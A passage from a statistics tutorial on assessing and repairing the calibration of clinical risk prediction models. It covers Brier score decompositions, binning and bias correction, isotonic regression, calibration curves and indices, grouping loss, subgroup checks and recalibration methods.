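Simple counting gave the event rates for models A and B, but most clinical models rarely predict the same risk twice. If patients are grouped by identical predictions, each group then has one member and an event rate of 0 or 1. The "recalibrated" predictions are just the outcomes, with a Brier score of zero. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* points out, the miscalibration term then equals the model's whole Brier score, and the resolution equals the uncertainty. If the 894 women all had different predicted risks, ADNEX would have a miscalibration of 0.133 and a resolution of 0.25, the highest possible. Random numbers with enough decimal places to avoid ties would have the same resolution.

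Evaluators therefore have to estimate the event rate at a given risk from patients with similar risks, either by sorting patients into bins or by fitting a curve. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, list requirements for a usable method. The parts should add up to the score, and none should be negative. A constant prediction should have zero resolution, and the uncertainty should depend only on the outcomes. The split should also remain informative when every prediction is different, which rules out grouping by identical predictions.

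### Choosing bins

Equal-width bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, are easy to read. But if the event is rare, nearly everybody falls into the first bin, and a handful of patients determine the event rates in the others. Equal-size bins, such as tenths of the sample, avoid nearly empty bins, but the top tenth might include predicted risks from 8% to 70%, grouping patients whom a doctor would treat very differently.

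Small changes in the bins can matter a lot. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted observed against predicted rates for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and the plots with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins looked drastically different. That isn't surprising with fewer than ten forecasts per bin on average, but many clinical validation studies have few events too.

Wide bins can also hide miscalibration. Suppose half the patients in a bin have a predicted risk of 10% and an event rate of 30%, and the other half have a predicted risk of 30% and an event rate of 10%. The bin's average prediction and event rate are both 20%, so it looks perfectly calibrated.

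### Why the three parts may not add up

The three-part formula is exact only if all patients in a bin have the same prediction. In practice, evaluators use the average prediction in each bin. In 2008, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out what is then missing:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty + V − C,

where V is the variance of the predictions within bins and C is twice the covariance of predictions and outcomes within bins, both averaged over patients.

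With all of model B's patients in a single bin, the formula becomes Yates's split. The usual three terms then add up to 0.200, and adding V (0.060) and subtracting C (0.090) gives B's Brier score of 0.170. In 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, Stephenson and colleagues found that the sum of the usual three terms exceeded the true score of 0.19 by up to 25% when they used few bins.

They suggest counting V and C as part of the resolution, because recalibration can't easily remove them. With all of B's predictions in one bin, this generalized resolution is 0.090 − 0.060 = 0.030, close to the resolution of 0.034 when they are split into their two natural groups.

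The components from Siegert's subtraction always add up to the Brier score, but the miscalibration term absorbs the discrepancy and can become negative. The recalibrated B has a Brier score of 0.126. If an evaluator puts everyone in one bin and replaces the predictions with 20%, the score rises to 0.160, so the miscalibration is −0.034 for a perfectly calibrated model. A reader of a published split can add up the parts and compare the total with the reported Brier score. A gap larger than rounding error usually means that the bins were too wide.

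### Spurious miscalibration

More bins reduce these problems but make another one worse. Take a calibrated model and a bin of m patients who all have a risk of r. Their observed event rate o varies around r by chance, with a variance of r(1 − r)/m, so the squared gap (r − o)² averages r(1 − r)/m instead of zero. The bin's weight is m/n, where n is the size of the whole sample. Multiply the two and m cancels, which leaves r(1 − r)/n for each bin. Over K bins,

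expected spurious miscalibration = Σ r(1 − r) ÷ n.

With ten bins, 500 patients and an average r(1 − r) of 0.12, this is 10 × 0.12 ÷ 500 = 0.0024. With 5,000 patients it is 0.00024. A perfectly calibrated model therefore looks ten times worse calibrated in the smaller study, so comparing miscalibration terms from samples of different sizes can mislead. Equal-size bins don't help, because bin size cancels out of the sum. If each patient has a separate bin, the sum becomes the whole expected Brier score, which is the collapse described above.

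For the log score, the same reasoning gives about 1/(2n) per bin whatever the risk, as long as each bin has a fair number of events and non-events. With ten bins and 500 patients, the total is about 0.01.

Chance differences between bins also look like real differences in risk, so they inflate the resolution. The expected excess is

(Σ r(1 − r) − d(1 − d)) ÷ n,

where d is the prevalence. If d is 20% in the ten-bin example, the excess is (1.2 − 0.16) ÷ 500 = 0.0021. The uncertainty term comes out too low by d(1 − d)/n, or 0.0003. The three errors cancel, so the Brier score itself is unbiased. Resolution is occasionally too low instead. With two bins whose event rates are 1% and 99%, the sum is only 0.02, far less than the 0.25 subtracted from it.

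### Correcting the bias

In *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, Ferro and Fricker (2012) estimate and remove these errors. They compute o(1 − o)/(m − 1) for each bin, then average over the bins, weighting each by its share of the patients. They subtract the result from both the miscalibration and the resolution. They then add d(1 − d)/(n − 1), where d is the observed prevalence, to both the resolution and the uncertainty. These corrections don't change the total score.

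Suppose an evaluator uses ten bins of 50 patients and finds a miscalibration of 0.0040. If o(1 − o) averages 0.12, the correction is 0.12 ÷ 49 = 0.0024. Subtracting it leaves 0.0016, so more than half of the apparent miscalibration was due to chance.

Ferro and Fricker show that no estimate of the split can be completely unbiased. If a bin has only one patient, for example, we can't estimate how much outcomes vary within it, and the correction formula would divide by zero. The corrected miscalibration can also be negative, as happens about half the time for a well-calibrated model. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's code, *Compute Brier score and its decomposition and Brier skill score*, returns the standard, within-bin and bias-corrected terms.

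This adjustment corrects for chance but not for miscalibration hidden inside wide bins. One way to avoid bins is to estimate each patient's event rate from all the other patients, giving most weight to those with similar predictions. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) shows that the bias of such an estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The evaluator still has to decide how quickly the weights fall as predictions become less similar, much like choosing the width of a bin.

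### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan recommend isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting event rates that never fall as the predicted risk rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes these rates. It sorts the patients by predicted risk and starts with each patient's own outcome as the event rate. Wherever a rate is higher than the next one, it merges the two groups and uses their combined rate, repeating this until the rates no longer fall.

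Here are six invented patients:

| Predicted risk | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After first merger | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After second merger | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The patient at 10% had the event and the one at 20% didn't, so they merge at a rate of 1/2. The patient at 30% didn't have it either, so all three merge at 1/3. The rates now rise from left to right, so the procedure stops.

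Siegert's subtraction gives the components from three Brier scores: 0.190 for the original predictions, 0.111 for the fitted rates, and 0.250 for a constant prediction of 50%. Miscalibration is therefore 0.190 − 0.111 = 0.079, and resolution is 0.250 − 0.111 = 0.139.

There are no bins to choose, so two analysts with the same data will get the same answer. The parts always add up, and neither miscalibration nor resolution can be negative. These guarantees hold for every proper score, because no other set of non-falling rates fits the sample better under any such score. For models A and B, the method gives exactly the terms already calculated by hand. In simulations across many sample sizes, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan also found that it estimated event rates more accurately than every binning scheme they tried.

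In the Niamey data, forecasts from a leading European weather centre had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the null score of 0.244. Their resolution of 0.044 was better than that of two of the three competing methods, but their miscalibration of 0.066 outweighed it.

### What isotonic regression assumes

Isotonic regression relies on the model putting patients in roughly the right order. This is usually reasonable, and when an estimated event rate dips as the predicted risk rises, chance is the most likely explanation. But the version of model B with swapped labels gives the low-risk patients the higher prediction, so isotonic regression merges everyone at 20%. The resolution becomes zero and the miscalibration 0.240, whereas grouping by prediction gave a resolution of 0.034. Both results are valid. The isotonic result shows what correcting the predictions could achieve while keeping the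 model's order, and the grouped result shows what it could achieve if the order could change.

A subtler failure can occur if, for example, the software treats a missing blood test as an extreme value and assigns high risks to some healthy patients. The true event rate would then decrease at the top of the risk scale, and the isotonic fit would flatten that decrease, so a binned plot is worth checking too.

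### Where it still overfits

In the six-patient example, the fitted rate for the two highest-risk patients is 100%, but two patients are too few to support that estimate. The method fits the rates to the same outcomes it then uses to score them, so the recalibrated score is too good, and the estimates of miscalibration and resolution both tend to be too high.

The size of the error depends on the formula. An evaluator could average the squared gaps between the predictions and the fitted rates instead of subtracting scores. The two formulas agree when everyone in a group has the same prediction, but in the six-patient example, averaging the squared gaps gives 0.046 and subtracting scores gives 0.079. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) compares two such formulas on insurance premiums with a true miscalibration of 1.23, and they give 0.99 and 1.26.

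*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) recommends estimating the curve on separate data or by cross-fitting. Cross-fitting divides the patients into, say, five parts, fits the curve on four of them, and uses it to recalibrate the predictions in the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every patient a recalibrated risk from a curve that didn't use that patient's outcome.

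Cross-fitting removes the overfitting but not the noise in the curve. Under the Brier score, subtracting scores now underestimates miscalibration on average, because a noisy curve recalibrates imperfectly, and the estimate can be negative. Averaging the squared gaps overestimates miscalibration on average, because the noise adds to the gaps. If the curve is right on average, the true value lies between the expected values of the two estimates, so it is useful to calculate both. When the estimates are far apart, the sample is too small to say much about miscalibration.

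### Plotting miscalibration against resolution

To compare several models, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) recommends plotting each one as a point, with miscalibration on the horizontal axis and resolution on the vertical axis. The prevalence model is at the origin.

Parallel diagonal lines join points with equal scores. Increasing both miscalibration and resolution by 0.01 leaves the score unchanged, so the lines rise at 45 degrees if both axes use the same scale. A model beats the null score if it is above the line through the origin and does worse if it is below. A is at (0, 0.010), just above the line, and B is at (0.044, 0.034), just below it. Perfect recalibration moves a point straight left to the vertical axis, so the highest point on the plot would then have the best score, whatever its present score.

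Four of the solar flare forecasts show why this is helpful. The uncertainty term is 0.211 for all of them.

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.144 | 0.138 |
| SIDC | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.172 | 0.158 |
| ASSA | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.184 | 0.176 |
| MCSTAT | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.193 | 0.159 |

NOAA is best on every measure. MCSTAT has the worst score because it is poorly calibrated; the plot shows that its resolution is nearly the same as SIDC's. Recalibration would give MCSTAT a better score than ASSA, which is already well calibrated and would gain little. The recalibrated scores in the last column are optimistic, because the recalibration used the same 577 days as the scores. The plot also doesn't show sampling error, and SIDC and MCSTAT are too close in resolution to rank by eye.

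### Confidence intervals

The bootstrap is the usual way to get an interval. It draws n patients from the sample with replacement, recalculates everything, including the bins or the isotonic fit, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the patients come from several hospitals, drawing whole hospitals is safer, because patients treated in the same place tend to resemble each other.

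The bootstrap is a poor test of whether a model is calibrated. An uncorrected miscalibration term is almost always above zero, so its bootstrap interval will exclude zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. A better test is to simulate outcomes many times, assuming the predicted risks are right, and compare the observed miscalibration with the simulated values. In the example with ten bins and 500 patients, the simulated values would average 0.0024, and about one in twenty would exceed 0.0045. An observed value of 0.004 would therefore be weak evidence of miscalibration. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan use the same idea to draw bands around the diagonal of a calibration plot.

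Estimates of the components can be clearer than estimates of the total score. For model B, with 1,000 patients, a rough 95% interval for the miscalibration is 0.033 to 0.055, so B is clearly miscalibrated. But B's Brier score is 0.010 worse than the null score, with an interval of −0.009 to 0.029, so the sample doesn't show whether B is worse than predicting the prevalence for every patient.

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) developed formal tests for comparing two forecasters on a single component in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*. They recalibrate with a straight line instead of isotonic regression, which they consider too prone to overfitting for this purpose. However, a straight line misses any curved miscalibration, such as predicted risks that are too high at both ends of the scale. In forecasts of US inflation, professionals usually didn't have a significantly better total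 score than consumers. The two groups were similarly calibrated, but the professionals discriminated significantly better.

### How many patients are enough?

A common rule of thumb is to have at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it, which Van Calster and colleagues suggested in 2016 for drawing flexible calibration curves. ADNEX's validation sample, with 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours, has more than twice the minimum in each group. Meeting the rule requires 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 20% and 20,000 at 1%.

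The model B example has exactly 200 events. That was enough to show that the model is miscalibrated but not to compare it with the null score, so meeting the rule doesn't guarantee enough data for every question. Newer methods, such as those Riley and colleagues published in 2021, start from the precision the evaluator wants and work back to the sample size. With n patients and prevalence d, the standard error of the log ratio of observed to expected events is about √((1 − d)/(nd)). If the prevalence is 20%, a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 1.1 around a ratio of 1 requires a standard error of 0.051, which takes about 1,540 patients and 310 events. With 200 events, the interval would be 0.88 to 1.13.

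The evaluator repeats the calculation for each measure that matters, such as the AUC and the calibration slope (which shows whether the predicted risks are too spread out or too close together), and uses the largest sample size. For the miscalibration and resolution terms, simulation is the simplest approach. The evaluator assumes a distribution of predicted risks, generates outcomes for samples of various sizes, and checks how large a sample must be for the components to be stable.

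### Uncertainty from the development data

All these intervals treat the model as fixed, but it was also developed from a limited sample, and different patients would have produced a somewhat different model. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, divide the total variance of a performance measure into parts due to development and validation. They use the uncertainty in the model's coefficients to generate thousands of plausible versions of the model, then evaluate each one on the validation sample. The variance between versions is the development part, and the average sampling variance within a version is the validation part.

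This was tried on a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, developed on 1,231 patients with 99 deaths and validated on 1,717 with 95 deaths.

| Measure | Share of variance from development |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 12% |
| Log score | 18% |
| AUC | 36% |
| Average observed minus predicted risk | 73% |
| Calibration slope | 78% |

Calibration was much more sensitive to the development sample than the overall scores were. On average, the predicted risks were 1.7 percentage points too high. The conventional interval for this excess was 0.7 to 2.8 points, but the interval that accounted for both kinds of uncertainty was −0.2 to 3.7 points, which includes zero.

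Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend reporting both intervals. For a hospital about to install the published formula, the conventional interval seems more relevant, since the hospital will use that exact formula on its patients. The wider interval is more useful for deciding whether to collect more development data, or for guessing how the next version of the model might perform.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

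Many models predict an event within a fixed period, such as death within five years. Some patients, called censored, leave the study before the period ends, so nobody knows whether they had the event. Excluding them distorts the event rates. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 10%. Ten have the event in the first year, 30 of the other 90 then move away, and the remaining 60 reach five years without it. Without the 30 who moved, the event rate is 10 out of 70, or 14%, and a model that may be perfectly calibrated seems to underestimate the risk.

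The usual remedy is to give extra weight to the patients who stayed. Two-thirds of the 90 completed the study, so each of the 60 counts as 1.5 patients. The event rate is then 10 ÷ (10 + 90) = 10%. The split works with any set of weights, so the evaluator can calculate the three terms for five-year risk using these weights instead of simple counts. The bias correction above needs adjusting because it counts every patient equally. The weights are right only if the patients who left had the same risk as similar patients who stayed. If people move away because they are getting sicker, the weighted event rate will be too low.

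Patients who die of another cause need to be handled differently from censored patients. Someone who dies in a car accident in the second year will never die of cancer, so for a model of cancer death the outcome is known and equals 0. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models* that counting such patients as censored overestimates the risk and could lead to overtreatment. The error can be large. Of the 50,000 breast cancer patients in one of their datasets, 12% had the event of interest and 21% had a competing one.

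Splitting the score for five-year predictions does not show whether one-year predictions are calibrated, so evaluators should repeat the split for every period that doctors will use. For predictions of a whole distribution, such as that of length of hospital stay, Arnold and colleagues study a score that adds up the Brier scores for every possible cut-off. Its components can be added up in the same way, but Arnold and colleagues warn that this still checks calibration one cut-off at a time.

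### More than two outcomes

ADNEX doesn't only separate benign from malignant tumours. It also gives probabilities for four types of malignancy, so each woman has five probabilities that add up to 100%. The Brier score for several classes is the sum of the squared differences over all of them. (With two classes this is Brier's original scale.)

Full calibration means that among women with the same five predicted probabilities, the five outcomes occur at those rates. Checking this directly is practically impossible because, even with probabilities rounded to the nearest 10%, there are 1,001 possible combinations, more than the number of women in the validation sample. Evaluators therefore usually treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question, split its Brier score and add up the terms. This tests a weaker property. Women given a 30% probability of one type may have that type 30% of the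 time overall, even if 30% is too high for those whose second most likely diagnosis is a benign tumour and too low for the rest.

This choice can change whether a loss is attributed to miscalibration or to poor discrimination. *Calibration in Context* examines seven image classifiers that sort pictures into ten classes. The study recalibrated each class separately by binning, without making the probabilities add up to 100% again. The class-by-class miscalibration fell by 86%, but the Brier score more than doubled, and the split attributed the increase to a loss of discrimination. The study then estimated the components with recalibrated probabilities that did add up to 100%. Most of the extra loss, compared with binned predictions that also added up to 100%, now appeared as miscalibration. Evaluators should therefore state which version of a multi-class split they report and give the total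 score next to it.

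## Finding out what kind of miscalibration it is

Model B's miscalibration term of 0.044 averages squared gaps between predicted and observed risk, so it doesn't show whether B's risks are too high or too low, or which patients get the worst predictions. An evaluator needs to know this because a model that overstates everyone's risk by a similar amount is easy to correct, while one that is right on average but wrong for older patients may need new predictors.

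### Height and spread

The simplest check compares the number of events with the number the model predicts, which is the sum of the predicted risks. B predicts 400 events and only 200 occur, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.5. A ratio below 1 means the predicted risks are too high on average. ADNEX had a ratio of 1.23, so its predicted risks were too low on average.

The calibration intercept measures the same error in log-odds. The odds of a 20% risk are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The evaluator fits the equation

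log-odds of the event = α + log-odds of the predicted risk

to the validation data, and α is the calibration intercept. It is zero if the expected number of events is right, negative if the risks are too high and positive if they are too low. For B it is −1.25. Adding −1.25 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 2/7, which turns 20% into 6.7% and 70% into 40%. The expected number of events is then 40 + 160 = 200.

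The calibration slope shows whether the risks are too spread out. It is β in the equation

log-odds of the event = a + β × log-odds of the predicted risk.

A slope below 1 means that the risks are too extreme. If β is 0.63 and a is zero, for example, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an event rate of 80%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have a rate of 20%. A slope above 1 means that the risks are too close together. (A supplementary table in the 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues gives these directions the wrong way round, though the main text has them right.)

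B's slope is 1.18, with a rough 95% interval of 1.00 to 1.37, so its risks are if anything too close together on the odds scale, even though its two predicted probabilities are further apart than the event rates. B's predictions imply that the odds of the event are 9 times higher in the high-risk group than in the low-risk group, but they are actually 14 times higher. B's main problem is that its risks are too high overall. Shifting its log-odds by −1.25 would cut the miscalibration term from 0.044 to 0.0004.

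Slopes below 1 are typical of overfitting, where a model reflects chance patterns in its development data. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) reports a simulation of patients with four predictors. A model of the correct type, fitted to only 100 of them, had a slope of 0.80 in 10,000 new patients. A model fitted to 10,000 patients had a slope of 1.00 in 10,000 new patients, but 0.75 in a validation sample of only 100, where the standard error was 0.27. A low slope in a small validation study may therefore be due to chance.

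A model's predicted risks can be wrong in both their average level and their spread. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 in 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its risks were too high on average and too extreme. The overestimation is surprising because 44% of the Innsbruck patients had the disease, compared with 31% of the development patients, and using a model where the disease is more common would normally make its risks too low.

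### The calibration curve

A calibration curve plots the event rate against the predicted risk. Perfect calibration is the diagonal, and where the curve runs below it, the predicted risks are too high. The evaluator needs this curve to see that a model overstates risks around 30% but is right everywhere else, because two numbers can't describe that pattern.

The evaluator can plot one point per bin or draw a smooth curve with a method such as loess, which gives the most weight to patients with similar predictions. Each binned point belongs at the average prediction in its bin. Silva Filho and colleagues show that plotting it at the bin's centre instead can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated by up to half the bin's width.

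The 2024 guidance recommends the smoothed curve with 95% confidence limits as the main tool for assessing calibration. The rule of thumb of 200 patients with the event and 200 without applies to this curve. For the intercept and slope, the 2016 paper by Van Calster and colleagues suggests at least 100 of each. If the sample is too small for the curve, leaving it out is better, because people tend to read meaning into its random bends.

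### Summary indices

Several indices reduce the curve to one number. Here p is a patient's predicted risk, o is the curve's event rate at that risk, and d is the prevalence.

- The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the mean of |p − o| over all patients.
- The estimated calibration index (ECI) is the mean of (p − o)² divided by the mean of (p − d)². The divisor is what the mean squared gap would be if the predictions carried no information, so that every group had the event rate d.
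- The expected calibration error (ECE) uses bins instead of a curve. It is the average gap between a bin's mean prediction and its event rate, weighted by the number of patients in the bin.

B's ICI and ECE are both 0.20 because its predictions are wrong by 20 percentage points on average. Its ECI is 0.04375 ÷ 0.10 = 0.44.

None of these shows whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. In the 2024 simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, one distorted version of the true risks was too high for everybody and another was too low. Their observed-to-expected ratios were 0.68 and 1.94, but their ICIs were nearly the same, at 0.145 and 0.148.

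The indices also depend on the choice of smoother or bins, and chance inflates them. Even the true risks had an average ICI of 0.021 and an average ECE of 0.033 in samples of 1,000. The recalibrated ADNEX had an ECE of 0.017, which lies below its bootstrap interval of 0.019 to 0.050. The ECI's divisor also grows as predictions move away from the prevalence, so if two models have the same miscalibration term, the one with more spread-out risks can look better calibrated.

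### Why the Hosmer–Lemeshow test misleads

Many published evaluations report a Hosmer–Lemeshow test instead. It sorts patients by predicted risk into groups, usually ten, and compares the observed and expected numbers of events in each. For a group of n patients with average predicted risk p, it divides the squared difference by np(1 − p). The sum over the groups gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the model is calibrated.

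The p-value depends on both the size of the miscalibration and the size of the sample. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a risk of 10% and another 100 a risk of 30%, and 15 and 35 of them have the event. The risks are five percentage points too low in both groups, but the sum is only 25/9 + 25/21 = 4.0, and p is 0.14. Now suppose a second model gives the same two risks to 100,000 patients each, and the risks are half a point too low. The sum is 39.7 and p is about two in a billion. An evaluator who relied on the test would keep the first model and reject the second, although the second is better calibrated. The result also depends on how the patients are grouped, and it doesn't show where the errors are or in which direction.

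### Four levels of calibration

The 2016 paper by Van Calster and colleagues arranges these checks into four levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What must be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the prevalence | Observed-to-expected ratio, or calibration intercept |
| Weak | The intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 | Both numbers, with confidence intervals |
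| Moderate | Among patients with a predicted risk of x%, x% have the event | Calibration curve |
| Strong | The predicted risk equals the event rate for every combination of predictor values | Event rate for each combination, rarely feasible |

Moderate calibration is what most people mean by calibration, and it is the definition used elsewhere here. B fails at the first level.

One of the distorted versions in the 2024 simulation passes the first level and fails the second. Van Calster and colleagues randomly raised or lowered nearly every true risk by four percentage points. The ratio of observed to expected events was still 1.000, because the errors cancelled out, but the slope fell to 0.885.

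Here is an invented model that passes the second level and fails the third:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Event rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 250 | 30% |
| 50% | 500 | 40% |
| 80% | 250 | 90% |

A model can predict 500 events when 500 occur, and have a calibration intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of exactly 1, even though every patient's predicted risk is ten percentage points away from the event rate among patients with the same prediction.

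A model with the wrong shape can also have a perfect intercept and slope while its smoothed curve leaves the diagonal. This happened in two of the 2016 simulations by Van Calster and colleagues. In one, the risk depended on the logarithm of a blood marker, but they fitted the model to the marker's raw value. In the other, they left out a strong interaction between two predictors. They calculated these results on the development data, where an ordinary logistic regression always has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so weak calibration there is no evidence in a model's favour.

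Their example of a model that passes the third level and fails the fourth uses the correct four predictors but gives two of them too much weight and two too little. In 10 million simulated patients, its calibration curve lay on the diagonal. Each predictor had three possible values, which makes 81 combinations, and the event rates for these combinations lay on both sides of the diagonal. At any given predicted risk, overestimates for some patients balanced underestimates for others.

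### Grouping loss

Model A could have the same fault. It gives 500 patients a risk of 10%, and 50 of them have the event. Suppose the true risk is 5% for half of these patients and 15% for the other half. The calibration curve looks perfect, but every prediction is wrong by five percentage points. The avoidable squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025 per patient in this group, or 0.00125 when averaged over all 1,000 patients. This is A's grouping loss, the error from giving the same predicted risk to patients whose true risks differ.

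Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, give a split that includes it. Under the Brier score,

score = miscalibration + grouping loss + irreducible loss,

where the grouping loss is the variance of the true risks among patients with the same prediction, averaged over all patients. The irreducible loss is the score of a model that predicts every true risk exactly. Together these two terms make up the refinement loss. Kull and Flach also separate out the part of the miscalibration that comes from a wrong average, which they call the adjustment loss. If B's high-risk group consists of 200 patients at 25% and 200 at 60%, as supposed earlier, the four terms are:

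| Term | Calculation for B | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment loss | (0.40 − 0.20)² | 0.04000 |
| Remaining miscalibration | 0.04375 − 0.04000 | 0.00375 |
| Grouping loss | 0.4 × 0.175² | 0.01225 |
| Irreducible loss | The rest | 0.11400 |
| Brier score | | 0.17000 |

The adjustment loss is how much B's loss would fall if we subtracted 20 percentage points from every prediction. This would give 600 patients a predicted risk of 0%, although 30 of them have the event. The Brier score would still improve, but the log score would become infinite. For the log score, Kull and Flach use a multiplicative adjustment instead.

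How much of a model's loss is irreducible, and how much is grouping loss, depends on the set of information about the patients being considered. Adding a new blood test to that set can turn part of the irreducible loss into grouping loss.

### Estimating the grouping loss

Nobody observes the true risks, so the evaluator can't calculate their variance. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, estimate a lower bound instead. They take cases with similar predictions, divide them into subgroups by their other characteristics, and measure how far the subgroups' event rates differ. They use half the data to fit a decision tree that defines the subgroups, and the other half to measure the event rates, so that overfitting doesn't inflate the differences.

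Suppose the evaluator divides A's 10% group by sex, and 20 of the 250 women and 30 of the 250 men have the event. The rates are 8% and 12%, so the variance between the subgroups is 0.02² = 0.0004. Chance alone would produce about 0.00018, and subtracting this leaves 0.00022. That is less than a tenth of the true variance of 0.0025, because sex is a poor guide to which patients are at 5% and which at 15%. A low estimate may only mean that the evaluator chose the wrong subgroups. A wide bin raises the estimate, because it mixes patients with different predictions and so adds variance that isn't grouping loss. The method corrects for this as well.

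Perez-Lebel and colleagues tried this on image and text classifiers, not on patients. They found substantial grouping loss in most of 15 image models when the test pictures were paintings, toys or tattoos, and recalibration didn't remove it. They found little or none on ordinary photographs. If clinical models behave similarly, the risk of grouping loss is greatest in hospitals whose patients differ from the development sample.

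Another approach works when several experts have judged each case. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2021) uses medical images with multiple labels. If three of five experts call a cell abnormal, 60% is a rough estimate of the probability for that image. With at least two labels per image, the evaluator can estimate the sum of miscalibration and grouping loss without bias, then subtract the miscalibration to get the grouping loss. But the labels estimate the probability that an expert will call the cell abnormal, which may differ from the probability that it is abnormal. The method also can't be used for outcomes such as death, which each patient has only once.

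The harm from grouping loss depends on the doctor's decision threshold. In A's 10% group, half the patients have a true risk of 5% and half have a true risk of 15%. With a threshold of 20%, the doctor treats nobody in the group, which is right for both halves. With a threshold of 12%, the doctor still treats nobody, but the half at 15% should be treated. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) work out the least and the most harm that a given variance in true risk within a group can cause. If the group's event rate c is below the threshold t, some harm is certain once the variance exceeds c(t − c). The variance in A's group is 0.0025, which is above the limit of 0.002 for a 12% threshold but below the limit of 0.010 for a 20% threshold.

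They tested their estimate of this harm on hate-speech detection, with six models and 14 datasets. It explained about half of the variation in how much retraining improved decisions beyond what recalibration did. The Brier score and AUC explained at most a tenth.

### Calibration in subgroups

The practical way to look for grouping loss is to draw separate calibration curves for several subgroups. Suppose the patients in A's 10% group with a true risk of 5% are all under 60, and those with a true risk of 15% are older. The overall curve then passes through the diagonal at 10%, but the younger patients' curve runs below it and the older patients' curve runs above it. With 250 patients in each half, the 95% intervals for the event rates are about 2–8% and 11–19%, so the sample is large enough to show the problem.

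The grouping variable doesn't have to be one of the model's predictors. Evaluators often choose sex, ethnicity or hospital to check whether a model is fair to each group. A model can be strongly calibrated and still fail such a check, because strong calibration concerns only the predictors in the model. The failure then suggests that the model lacks a useful predictor.

However, subgroups soon become too small. Dividing each half of A's group by three more yes-or-no variables leaves about 31 patients per subgroup, with one or two events in each of the younger ones. An evaluator who checks 20 subgroups should also expect about one to fall outside its 95% limits by chance. Evaluators therefore do best to choose a few subgroups before looking at the data, preferably ones where there is a medical reason to expect a difference.

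### Is strong calibration a realistic aim?

Van Calster and colleagues (2016) call strong calibration utopian for four reasons. Nobody knows the correct form of the model, or whether there is one. Regression models tend to give risks that are too extreme in new patients, even if the individual coefficient estimates are unbiased. The model would have to capture every non-linear effect and interaction correctly, which is unrealistic with continuous predictors. And errors in measuring the predictors differ between hospitals.

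In their simulation, a model with the correct formula and 10,000 development patients still didn't match the event rates of all 81 combinations in 10,000 new patients. With about 120 patients per combination, chance alone moves an event rate by four or five points, so even correct predictions would show some mismatches. The result is therefore limited evidence against the model, but it shows how hard strong calibration is to verify. They also worry that people who pursue strong calibration will build complicated models that overfit. They recommend aiming for moderate calibration, which guarantees that using the model is no worse on average than treating everyone or no one.

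The case for wanting more is that a calibrated model can still give individual patients the wrong risk. Perez-Lebel and colleagues imagine a calibrated model that gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. If half of them are certain to have it and the other half have a 20% risk, the 60% figure is wrong for everyone in the group. Van Calster and colleagues also compared a recalibrated version of a faulty model with the true, strongly calibrated model, and found that the true model led to better treatment decisions.

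Both arguments seem right. Strong calibration is a poor target for developers because they can't reach it or tell whether they have, but evaluators should still look for large errors in groups that are easy to identify. If the people at 20% and those at 100% differ in age or in a test result already on file, a subgroup plot can reveal the error before anyone quotes 60% to a patient. No analysis of the validation sample will find the error if they differ only in something that nobody has measured.

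## Repairing calibration without losing discrimination

Recalibration replaces each predicted risk with a function of that risk. For model B, it replaces 20% with 5% and 70% with 42.5%. If higher predictions always get higher new values, the patients' ranking and the AUC don't change. Resolution stays the same as long as different predictions get different new values. If two predictions get the same new value, resolution falls if the patients who received them have different event rates.

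Recalibration methods differ mainly in how many parameters must be estimated from local patients (those at the hospital that plans to use the model). Extra parameters can correct more kinds of error, but each one adds estimation error, which worsens the mean log score in new patients by roughly 1/(2n), where n is the number of local patients.

### Estimating one number or two

An *intercept shift* adds the calibration intercept, −1.25 for B, to every patient's log-odds. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* explains that this method suits settings where the event rate may differ. The intercept depends on the outcomes only through the total number of events, so a hospital can make the shift if it knows how many of its patients had the event, even if it doesn't know which ones.

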